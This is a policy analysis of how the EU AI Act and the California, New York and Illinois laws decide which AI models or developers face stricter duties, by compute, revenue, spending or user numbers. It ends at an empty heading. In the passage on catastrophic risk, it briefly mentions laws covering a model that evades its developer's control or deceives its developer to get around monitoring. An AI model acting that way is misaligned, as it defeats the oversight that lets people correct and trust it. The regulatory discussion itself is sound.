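Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission decided that general-purpose models have too many uses for a precise list of required tasks, so it relied on these two criteria, which are easier to check. It singles out language because language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason.

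The threshold of 10^23 FLOP comes from a recital that treats models as general if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained on a large amount of data. Developers typically use about that much compute to train a model of that size. The Commission's draft had proposed 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised the figure after dropping universities' and non-profits' research-only models from its sample.

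The remaining sample shows why the Commission counts operations and not just parameters. One language model has 3.8 billion parameters but falls below the threshold, because training it on 3.3 trillion tokens took only 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another has only 600 million parameters but is above the threshold, at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens.

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP solely to transcribe speech generates text and exceeds the threshold of 10^23 FLOP, but it is not general-purpose if it can do nothing else well. A model below the threshold can also be general-purpose if it can do a wide range of tasks.

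The EU applies its compute threshold only to general-purpose models, however much computation a narrow model's developer uses. Even a weather model that exceeded the Future of Life Institute's compute cap would stay outside the EU's upper tier.

### The second step: 10^25 FLOP

The upper tier is for models with "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the text in force since July 27, 2026.

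A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets this condition or the provider learns that it will. Providers allocate computing power before they start the main training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total by then. If the estimate is below the threshold, they must keep monitoring the total while they develop the model.

The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 percent. A provider that estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25 and exceeded the threshold without knowing it.

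According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider can contest the classification by submitting arguments with its notification that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the Commission asks for evidence such as test results, forecasts of the model's performance and the tools it is likely to use. The provider cannot use safeguards as an argument, because a model with good safeguards still has risks that someone must keep managing.

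Providers must meet the extra duties while they contest the classification. If the Commission accepts a provider's arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. If it rejects them, the duties apply from the date the model crossed the threshold.

A provider's chances of rebutting the presumption may improve over time. The Commission treats high-impact capabilities as a level that rises as the most advanced models improve, but the threshold stays at 10^25 until someone changes it. A model just above the threshold could have been among the best when the Act passed but be well behind the best two years later. The Commission will consider how far a model exceeds the threshold, so the presumption should be weakest for models close to it.

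### A worked estimate for Llama 3.1 405B

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The standard estimate gives

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

This is almost four times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but well below the 10^26 FLOP used in several US state laws. The model would still fall between the two thresholds if the estimate were off by 30 percent in either direction. With the same number of parameters, Meta's model would have crossed the EU threshold after about 4.1 trillion training tokens and reached 10^26 FLOP after about 41 trillion.

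The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so multiplying by the total would overstate the computation. Their providers can instead multiply the number of chips by the chips' running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved.

An NVIDIA H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. If it runs at half that speed, as the Commission assumes in one example, 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for 23 days. In the same time, 100 chips would reach the general-purpose threshold of 10^23 FLOP.

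### Companies that modify a model

Many companies adapt a model that another company trained. The European Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

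For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the original training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train the model on another 5.2 trillion tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning, such as Indeed's additional training of Qwen3-8B, uses far less. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion and expects it to matter more in future.

If the modifier does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the Commission instead sets the limit at a third of the relevant threshold. For a systemic-risk model, that is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A company modifying Llama would face a limit about four times lower if it did not know, and could not estimate, how much compute Meta had used to train the model.

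Anyone who modifies an ordinary general-purpose model with enough compute to exceed the threshold only has to document their own changes and data. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the modified one is too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks.

The one-third rule fits agents poorly because a company can turn a model into an agent without further training. Giving a model a browser, a memory and permission to make purchases may change what it can do far more than training it on another trillion tokens. But these additions don't increase training compute, so under this rule a developer who makes them would not become the provider of a new model. The developer may still have duties as the provider of an AI system, depending mainly on the system's purpose.

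### Designation without the compute threshold

The Commission can also place a general-purpose model in the upper tier by decision, even if its training took less than 10^25 FLOP. It may act on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Annex XIII lists the criteria:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the amount of training compute
- the types of input and output
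- results on benchmarks and other evaluations
- the number of business users and other users.

The criterion on evaluations, point (e), includes how many tasks the model can do without further training, its level of autonomy and the tools it can access. The European Commission relies on this criterion for its view that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for the models behind agents, although autonomy is only one factor in deciding whether a model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

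Point (e) does not specify how much autonomy is enough, and it refers to the tools a model has access to, although the scaffold usually determines them. Suppose a provider releases a modest model without tools, and other companies build it into agents that can break into computer networks. The Commission would have to decide whether the model has access to tools that its provider never supplied. If so, the provider's tier could depend on what other companies build.

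Designation also comes late. The additional duties begin when the Commission informs the provider that it has designated the model. Under the compute presumption, they begin when the model crosses the threshold, possibly during training. By the time a model has shown unusual autonomy in use, its provider may already have published the weights, and better security could no longer stop people from copying them. Six months after designation, the provider can ask the Commission to reassess it, but only for new reasons.

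It is hard to tell how much the power will matter in practice. The Commission's guidelines and its page on agents describe it, but neither they nor the Commission's *General FAQ* name a model designated under it. The Commission has published no level of autonomy or test score at which it would act, so a provider of a model below 10^25 FLOP cannot easily predict whether the model will be designated.

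### The Code of Practice on autonomous capabilities

Providers can show that they meet their duties by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. A provider that does not follow the Code must explain why its own measures are adequate.

The Code's safety and security chapter requires providers of systemic-risk models to consider a model's autonomous capabilities and its use in agents when they manage its risks. The European Commission refers to passages on safeguards, sources of risk and model evaluation. A provider that expects customers to build agents with its model would presumably have to test how the model behaves with tools, since testing only conversation could miss much of the risk.

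Gardhouse and colleagues find that relatively little of the Act itself addresses people misusing agents, while the Code requires extensive measures to prevent misuse and protect models from attack. They also warn that the Code gives providers considerable discretion, which could weaken its limits on agents.

Autonomy plays much the same role here as in Article 14. It affects how a provider must manage a systemic-risk model, but only after the compute threshold or a designation has put the model in the upper tier. An agent built on an 8-billion-parameter model could work alone for hours, and the model's provider might still have none of these duties.

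### The case for compute

The European Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, but considers using it the most suitable approach at present because so many developers have to check whether the rules apply to them. A small company can estimate compute by multiplying its model's parameters by its training tokens, which is much cheaper than testing the model on hundreds of tasks.

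Another advantage of a compute threshold is that providers can apply it before training. A provider that has reserved 10,000 chips for a month can already tell that it is likely to exceed 10^25 FLOP. By contrast, according to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better only after its release.

The threshold also exempts most developers from the heavier duties. The European Commission wrote in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (December 2024) that only a handful of companies were developing systemic-risk models. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of these models while protecting trade secrets. The list is valuable because many developers do not disclose their parameters and training data, so outsiders can only estimate how many models exceed 10^25 FLOP. The Act does not require a list of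 models that exceed only 10^23 FLOP, and their providers do not have to notify the Commission.

The cost of training helps keep small firms below the threshold, but it will do so less as computation gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million in 2024 and would cost about $3.5 million in 2026, excluding salaries and failed experiments.

### The case against compute

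Developers have several ways to improve a model, and the EU's count includes only some of them.

| Way to make a model more capable | Counted toward 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| A longer main training run | Yes |
| Further training afterwards, including reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Generating private training data | Yes, including data the developer discards |
| Learning from a larger model | Not the training of the larger model |
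| Finding better methods through experiments | No |
| Letting the finished model reason for longer | No |
| Adding tools and a scaffold | No |

#### Better training methods

As training methods improve, developers need less computation to reach the same performance. In *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks computing power in AI, compares the leading models with open ones that run on a personal computer. Epoch expects any new capability of the leading models to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year.

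Models small enough to run on a good home computer once compressed can stay below the threshold. Training one with 32 billion parameters on 36 trillion tokens, the number used for the 600-million-parameter model in the Commission's sample, would take about 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The Act would not presume that such a model carries systemic risk, even if it could do what only the most advanced models could do a year earlier.

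Whether this is a flaw depends on the kind of risk. A company's power over a market may depend on its lead over competitors, so a standard that moves with the most advanced models makes sense there. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is still dangerous after a better model exists, and may become more dangerous as more people get access to it. For such risks, a fixed level of capability would be a better standard than a comparison with the best models.

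#### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it according to how well it does. For GPT-5, OpenAI relied heavily on training after the main run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* concludes that, as a result, GPT-5 probably took less training compute than its predecessor. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that each earlier GPT model was roughly 100 times larger than the one before. Continuing that trend would have required about 10^27 FLOP for GPT-5's main run.

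This weakens the link between compute and capability, since a ranking by compute would put GPT-5 below an older model. But it does not show that the EU threshold failed, because Epoch compared the two models only with each other, and the threshold misses a model only if the model's total compute falls below it. The European Commission also counts training after the main run, contrary to Heim and Koessler's 2024 advice, so a developer cannot escape the threshold by moving computation from one stage to the other. Epoch expected OpenAI to use more total compute again for GPT-6, once it had worked out how to scale up the later stage.

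Epoch's comparison covers only the final training run. If experiments are included, GPT-5 probably took more computation to develop than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, and most of its computing power in 2024 went to experiments. The Commission doesn't count experiments that only teach the developer how to train better. Their computation would be hard to divide among models, since one discovery can improve many later ones. But without it, two models with the same official total may have required very different amounts of research.

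#### Distillation

Distillation can produce a capable small model with a low official compute total. Suppose a company uses Llama 3.1 405B to generate a trillion tokens of private text, then trains a new 8-billion-parameter model on them. Generating a token takes about a third as much computation as training the same model on it, so generating the text takes about 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Training the small model takes about 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP.

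The official total is about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the EU threshold. If the company also had to count Llama's own training, as Aguirre proposes for his cap, the total would be about 3.9 × 10^25 and the small model would be in the upper tier.

Neither answer is satisfactory. The Commission's rule could miss a small model that inherits a dangerous skill. Aguirre's would catch that model, but also every weak one that learned from the same source, perhaps including a program like the one LinkedIn trained to explain job matches. Testing a small model would show whether it had the dangerous skill, but the regulator would first need a reason to test it.

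#### Computation after release

A finished model can often solve harder problems if it reasons for longer. A model the size of Llama 3.1 405B uses about 8 × 10^14 operations to generate 1,000 tokens and about 8 × 10^17 to generate a million. Its training total is the same either way, so the threshold applies equally whether the model gives a quick answer or works for days as an agent. Aguirre's separate cap on running speed partly addresses this problem. The EU has no such cap, although the Code's rules on evaluation and agentic use can cover long-running agents once their model is in the upper tier.

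### A first filter and its possible revision

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept most of these objections, because they recommend compute only as a first filter. Under the EU's rules, a provider can contest the classification if its model is less capable than its compute suggests, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it is more capable than its compute suggests.

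Unnecessary duties are easier to correct than missed risks. A provider whose model is above the threshold knows that the duties apply and has a strong incentive to challenge them. Nobody has to report a model below the threshold, so the Commission or its scientific panel must find it and gather enough evidence to designate it.

Heim and Koessler would attach only light, provisional duties to a compute threshold used as a filter. But crossing the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP triggers all the upper-tier duties at once, and they remain unless the Commission accepts the provider's objections. In the EU's favor, one of those duties is to evaluate the model, which is the closer examination a filter is supposed to lead to.

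Article 51 requires the Commission to change the threshold or add benchmarks when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art. A single compute threshold cannot account for both efficiency gains and growth in the largest training runs. More efficient training is a reason to lower the threshold, since smaller runs can produce equally capable models. But as the largest runs grow, more models exceed 10^25 FLOP without being among the most advanced, which is a reason to raise it.

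The Digital Omnibus left the threshold at 10^25, and the consolidated text of July 27, 2026 contains no additional benchmark. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, its in-house scientific service, has assembled a pool of experts to advise on how to classify general-purpose and systemic-risk models. The Commission has also said it may use benchmarks to judge generality in future. It can change the 10^23 figure by revising its guidelines, but it needs a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, to change the 10^25 threshold.

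Benchmarks could identify a distilled model that the compute threshold misses, but a provider could only forecast the model's score before training it. The Commission could keep the compute threshold for duties that must begin early and add a capability test before release. It would still have to decide which models below 10^25 FLOP to test, perhaps starting with those advertised by their developers for use in agents.

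## Compute and company revenue in California, New York and Illinois

Three US states also regulate the most capable models by training compute. Their threshold is ten times the EU's, and the fuller duties apply only to companies with high revenue. California enacted the first of these laws, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), on September 29, 2025. New York and Illinois have since adopted nearly the same tests.

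### California's two tests

The first test concerns the model. SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general use and adaptable to many tasks, so a narrow model is not covered, however much compute its training took.

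The count includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. If a developer spends 9 × 10^25 operations on the main training run and another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, which exceeds the threshold. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model, if it intends to exceed the threshold. Llama 3.1 405B used less compute than that, so training it did not make Meta a frontier developer, regardless of the company's revenue.

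Under the second test, a frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a corporation cannot escape the test by moving its AI laboratory into a subsidiary that sells nothing. Revenue from any business counts, including retail and advertising.

| Duty in California | Other frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
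|---|---|---|
| Transparency report with each new model | Basic facts, such as release date, languages and intended uses | Also summaries of catastrophic risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Same |
| Employees who report serious dangers | No retaliation | Also an anonymous internal channel |
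| Safety framework | None | Publish it, follow it and review it yearly |
| Risks from the developer's internal use of its models | None | Send the state a summary, normally every three months |
| Civil penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The most important of these duties is the safety framework, in which a large developer explains how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it then applies and how it protects the model's weights from theft. The developer chooses its own standards, but breaking them is a violation. For a company just over the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

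According to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the revenue test puts the stricter duties on developers with more resources. An earlier draft set the threshold at $100 million and required independent audits from 2030. The bill's sponsors raised the threshold to $500 million and dropped the audits to address opponents' concerns, so the final figure was based more on compromise than on any estimate of danger.

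When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the predecessor to SB 53, in 2024, he warned that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered. SB 53 leaves this objection unresolved. In the law's findings, the legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that this may require another law.

### New York's change from spending to revenue

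New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally defined a "large developer" by its spending. Under the version the legislature passed in 2025, a company qualified if it had spent more than $5 million on compute for at least one frontier model and more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if its compute cost more than $5 million.

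An amendment signed on March 27, 2026 replaced these tests before they took effect. The new text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's definitions almost word for word and applies from January 1, 2027. The table compares two hypothetical companies, each with a model trained using more than 10^26 operations.

| Compute spending on frontier models | Annual revenue | 2025 version | 2026 version |
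|---|---|---|---|
| $150 million | $40 million | Full duties | Lighter duties |
| $35 million | $2 billion | No duties | Full duties |

The second company is realistic. If computing prices have followed the trend that Heim and Koessler reported, a training run of 10^26 operations now costs about $35 million.

Aligning the two laws saves developers from having to classify themselves under two different tests. Revenue is also easier to establish than compute spending, since companies already report it to tax authorities, while the cost of a training run depends on how a company values its own chips or a cloud provider's discount. However, spending on frontier models measures AI development, whereas revenue mainly shows whether a company can afford to comply.

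New York's duties are stricter than California's in several respects. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and a large developer can face a penalty of $3 million for a repeat violation. Large developers must also file a statement of their ownership and contacts with a new state office, renew it every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. Academic research at accredited New York universities is exempt.

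### Audits in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois' SB 315 on July 6, 2026. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Levi, Ridgway and colleagues identify its main addition as a yearly audit, in which an independent third party checks whether a large frontier developer complies. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the safety framework and audit requirements begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

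The audits address a weakness in the other two laws, which rely on what developers write about themselves, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) points out. An auditor can find that a company skipped a test it had promised to run, but a company that promised very little in its framework could pass easily.

Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard because developers of frontier models operate across the country. A company that is large in one of these states will usually be large in all three and will have to meet the strictest version of each duty.

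### Federal plans and California's review

Congress could still override, or pre-empt, the state laws. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 to block state AI rules, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to pre-empt those it considers too burdensome, according to AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026).

The main federal proposals use the same triggers as the state laws. A June 2026 draft applied to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue and would have required audits every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July, covers developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. It would have barred states from adding their own obligations on risk transparency, audits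 and incident reports.

On November 19, Lori Trahan, co-author of the FRONTIER Act, outlined a revision that would preserve more protective state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes, and she may proceed without him (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In early December there was still no comprehensive federal law, so the state laws stand. If the bill passes in either form, compute will remain the trigger.

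California may change its definitions first. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It has to consider whether companies can tell before training whether the law will apply to them, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the result, all of which favor compute and revenue over autonomy.

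The department can only advise, and changing a definition takes a new law. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general change definitions by regulation. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, contrasts this with the EU, where the Commission can amend the compute threshold itself. A new threshold in California would not change the law in New York or Illinois. The center wants a federal agency to maintain a single definition based on dangerous capabilities, partly because the state definitions may diverge.

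### Autonomy as a risk to assess

A model's autonomy does not affect whether these laws apply to its developer. It matters because it is part of the definition of "catastrophic risk", which large developers must assess. California and New York define this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do at least one of the following:

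- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The first item does not require autonomy, so an expert virology model that only answers questions can pose a catastrophic risk. The Future of Life Institute's count would put the same model in a low tier. But the model has to be a frontier model, and a specialized one would probably be too narrow or too small to qualify.

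For cyberattacks, autonomy can determine whether a risk counts. An attack fits the definition if an agent shuts down a power grid on its own and causes $2 billion in damage, but an equally damaging attack may not fit if a criminal directs the same model through every step, because a person has supervised it. In its analysis, the Assembly committee justifies the focus on unsupervised conduct by arguing that earlier technologies could not commit crimes with so little human prompting. Neither statute defines "meaningful" supervision, but California's privacy rules set out when a human reviewer counts.

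If a large developer gives its frontier model new tools and lets it work for days without approval, the company's tier stays the same. But the company has to assess whether the model could now carry out a serious attack alone, apply the safeguards in its framework and summarize the assessment when it releases the model. A company the law doesn't cover has none of these duties, even if it builds an equally autonomous agent. Under an autonomy trigger, the agent's autonomy could by itself bring that company under the law.

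The two approaches also differ in who sets the threshold. Legislators set the compute and revenue thresholds, and a company can check whether it meets them. For catastrophic risk, each large developer decides how much autonomous capability is too much and how to test for it. Developers can update these standards as the technology changes, but two of them could reach opposite conclusions about equally capable models without either breaking the law.

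Autonomy can directly trigger one duty, which is to report certain incidents. Any frontier developer must report a loss of control that causes death or injury. It must also report a model that deceives it to get around its monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

### The case for regulating the company

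SB 53 still uses compute to identify the companies it regulates. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that laws on frontier AI should instead depend mainly on facts about the developer. Their sample rule would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion developing advanced general models in the previous year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

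They argue in part that regulators will struggle to count compute consistently. The EU, for example, counts the operations a developer uses to generate private training data, while the state laws do not mention them. A model that took 9 × 10^25 operations to train and 2 × 10^25 to generate its data is above 10^26 by the EU's method, but its developer could argue that it is below California's threshold. Another state might set the same threshold and count the operations used to generate data.

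They also argue that some dangers do not come from any single model. A spy might steal a company's training methods, or an employee might sabotage its security. A developer might connect dozens of small models, each below the threshold, into a system more dangerous than one large model. A rule that applies to the whole company can cover all of these. It also avoids the question of when an updated model counts as a new one, because the company can report at regular intervals on everything it is building.

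US regulators approve each drug because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Bank regulators supervise the bank itself, since its products can become risky overnight if it is badly run. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers because their models and safeguards keep changing.

Regulating AI based on dangerous capabilities instead of compute would give developers a reason not to look for those capabilities, and the public depends largely on developers to discover them. A trigger based on spending would not create this incentive.

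One objection is that companies could split their spending among several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious because there are so few developers. SB 53 similarly combines a developer's revenue with that of its affiliates.

They find it harder to answer the objection that dangerous models may spread beyond the largest companies. If a small firm can build a model that helps terrorists make a biological weapon, a rule that applies only to big spenders won't cover it. They accept this and say they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. They argue only that the leading companies would still need rules of their own.

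A company test may also add little to a compute threshold. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, notes that the cost of training the largest models already exempts small developers. That exemption weakens as prices fall, which is a reason to add a second test, but not necessarily one based on revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan's own example measures spending on AI development. They also suggest that a law could, as an intermediate step, combine a compute trigger with duties for the whole company, which the state laws partly do.

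### Three companies at the edge of the rules

The table applies the state laws and Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample rule to three hypothetical companies.

| | Well-funded laboratory | Small firm that distills a frontier model | Company that builds agents on another company's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own training compute | 2 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^23 | None |
| Annual revenue | $40 million | $10 million | $5 billion |
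| Yearly spending on developing models | $1.5 billion | $3 million | None |
| State laws | Lighter duties | No duties | No duties |
| Sample spending rule | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The laboratory might have one of the most capable models in the world, but it is not required to have a safety framework. Its investors' revenue counts only if they control the laboratory. It can use the model internally without publishing even the basic transparency report, which is required only when it makes a model available to others. It would still have to report critical safety incidents. If its revenue reached $600 million in 2027, it would become a large developer in January 2028, perhaps years after it trained the model.

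SB 53 gives California a way to correct this by directing the Department of Technology to keep the definition of a large developer focused on "well-resourced" companies. A laboratory that spends $1.5 billion a year is clearly well-resourced, so the department could recommend that either high revenue or high spending on AI be enough to meet the definition.

The state laws do not cover the small firm because it trained its new model with far fewer than 10^26 operations. The rule that adds later fine-tuning to the original training run does not change this, since the firm trained a separate model on the larger one's output. If the firm instead fine-tuned a frontier model with public weights, the modified model could exceed the threshold, but the firm would probably still not be a frontier developer, because the definition refers to the compute that the company itself has used or intends to use.

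New York's 2025 version would not have covered this firm either, because the firm had not spent $100 million on compute. That version could have covered small models that a large developer distilled from its own frontier model, though. Under the current definitions, such a model needs no transparency report if its own training stayed below 10^26. But California's whistleblower rules protect certain employees of a frontier developer who report a catastrophic risk from any of its foundation models, including small ones.

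The agent company has ten times the revenue of a large developer but has not trained a frontier model, so the revenue test never applies. Its agents may work unsupervised with access to customers' bank accounts and networks. The model's developer, not the agent company, must assess catastrophic risk, but it may not know what tools the agents have. If an agent causes a critical safety incident, the developer must report it to the state once it discovers it. The agent company may report the incident, as any member of the public can, but does not have to.

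The federal FRONTIER Act would not change this much. It would place the lightest requirements on companies that only use other firms' AI tools, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. To reach the agent company, legislators would need a trigger based on what its agents do, how independently they act or how many people use them.

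## Thresholds based on the number of users

A threshold based on the number of users can cover a company that builds popular products on another developer's model, because it applies regardless of who trained the model.

### Why the number of users matters

Some harms are unlikely or slight for each person but serious across a population. Suppose a chatbot badly worsens the mental health of one in every 10,000 people who use it for a year. With 5,000 users, the expected number of cases is 0.5. With 20 million users, it is 2,000, although the risk to each person is the same.

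Harm to public debate also depends on how many people use the same assistant. If 100 assistants with similar audiences each have their own political slant, their effects partly cancel out, whereas a single assistant serving all those people would give everyone the same slant. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre counts bias among the risks that become relevant when many people use a model, whether or not its capabilities are at the frontier.

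The number of users only roughly measures exposure. If 10 million people each use a service for five minutes a month, they spend about 830,000 hours on it. If one million people each talk to a chatbot for two hours a day, they spend 60 million hours a month. The chatbot has a tenth of the users but 72 times the hours, and is more likely to become a harmful habit.

### Five rules and their numbers

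| Rule | Threshold | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | 45 million monthly users in the EU | Risk assessments, audits, data for researchers |
| EU AI Act, Annex XIII | 10,000 registered business users in the EU; no figure for end users | Presumption of high market impact |
| California AI Transparency Act | More than one million monthly visitors or users | Tool for detecting AI content, marks in images, video and audio |
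| China's rules on human-like AI services (December 2025 draft) | One million registered or 100,000 monthly active users | Security assessment |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | An average of one million daily users in South Korea | Foreign company must appoint a local representative |

The Digital Services Act is the EU's law on online services such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. Its recitals, in the Council of the EU's text, justify the threshold of 45 million users as a tenth of the EU's population, a share at which a service's risks may have a disproportionate impact. The largest services must assess their risks, including interface designs that may encourage addictive behavior. The Commission must adjust the threshold if the population changes by at least 5 percent, according to the article reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*.

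California's threshold applies to generative AI systems that are publicly accessible in the state, and the law does not limit the user count to Californians. Its duties took effect in August 2026 and are fairly light. They do not require a chatbot that produces only text to mark its output.

China's rules for services that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally took effect on July 15, 2026. The draft of these rules set a threshold of 100,000 monthly users, which is less than 0.01 percent of China's population, so it would cover even niche products. The draft also required a security assessment at launch and after major technical changes.

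South Korea's threshold has the narrower purpose of identifying companies that must give the authorities a contact in the country. High revenue can also trigger this duty, while the Act's stricter requirements depend on training compute or use. Counting daily users gives more weight to people who use a service often. A service that three million people each use on one day a month averages only about 100,000 daily users.

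### ChatGPT's search function

On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", the Digital Services Act's upper tier for search. ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to be designated, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. OpenAI must publish the average number of monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU every six months.

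| Period ending | Average monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

The first two figures come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* and the latest from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page. OpenAI published its first figure above the threshold on October 22, 2025. Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms* described designation as still hypothetical at that point, because it was unclear whether ChatGPT fitted any of the law's categories. Brandstätter (2026) reported in *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* that the Commission was still working on this question six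 months later.

The number of users matters only if the service is an online platform or a search engine. The Commission eventually called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can answer questions by searching the web, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*.

It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the duties cover. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reads the designation as covering information retrieval but not conversation. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, agree that search users are only a small part of ChatGPT's audience. But they point out that OpenAI must also assess risks from "related systems", which could include the chat function. If Stan is right, OpenAI might not have to assess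 ChatGPT's effects on someone who confides in it every evening but never triggers a web search.

The additional duties begin in January 2027, four months after the designation. OpenAI will have to assess and reduce risks, including those to minors, elections and users' mental well-being, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. It will also have to pay for yearly independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. Breaking the rules can cost a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual revenue.

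### Business users and end users in the AI Act

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act considers the number of users of a model, rather than of a service as in the Digital Services Act. Annex XIII of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has a high impact on the EU market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The number of registered end users is a separate criterion, with no minimum specified. Both are among the criteria for placing a model in the upper tier when its training compute is below the compute threshold.

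The Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest digital companies, also uses a threshold of 10,000 business users, together with 45 million monthly end users, according to the law firm De Bandt. But it counts businesses that were active during the year, while Annex XIII of the AI Act counts registered businesses, including any that open an account with a model's provider and never return.

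Before placing a model that meets the presumption in the upper tier, the Commission must still decide whether the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a systemic-risk model. This is difficult for a popular model with modest capabilities, because the Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The provider could argue that a model without such capabilities cannot pose systemic risk, however many people use it. The Commission could reply that the Act would not list reach among the criteria if only capability mattered. The Joint Research Centre has proposed a method for measuring reach and suggests using it alongside other criteria, where appropriate.

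### Who counts as a user

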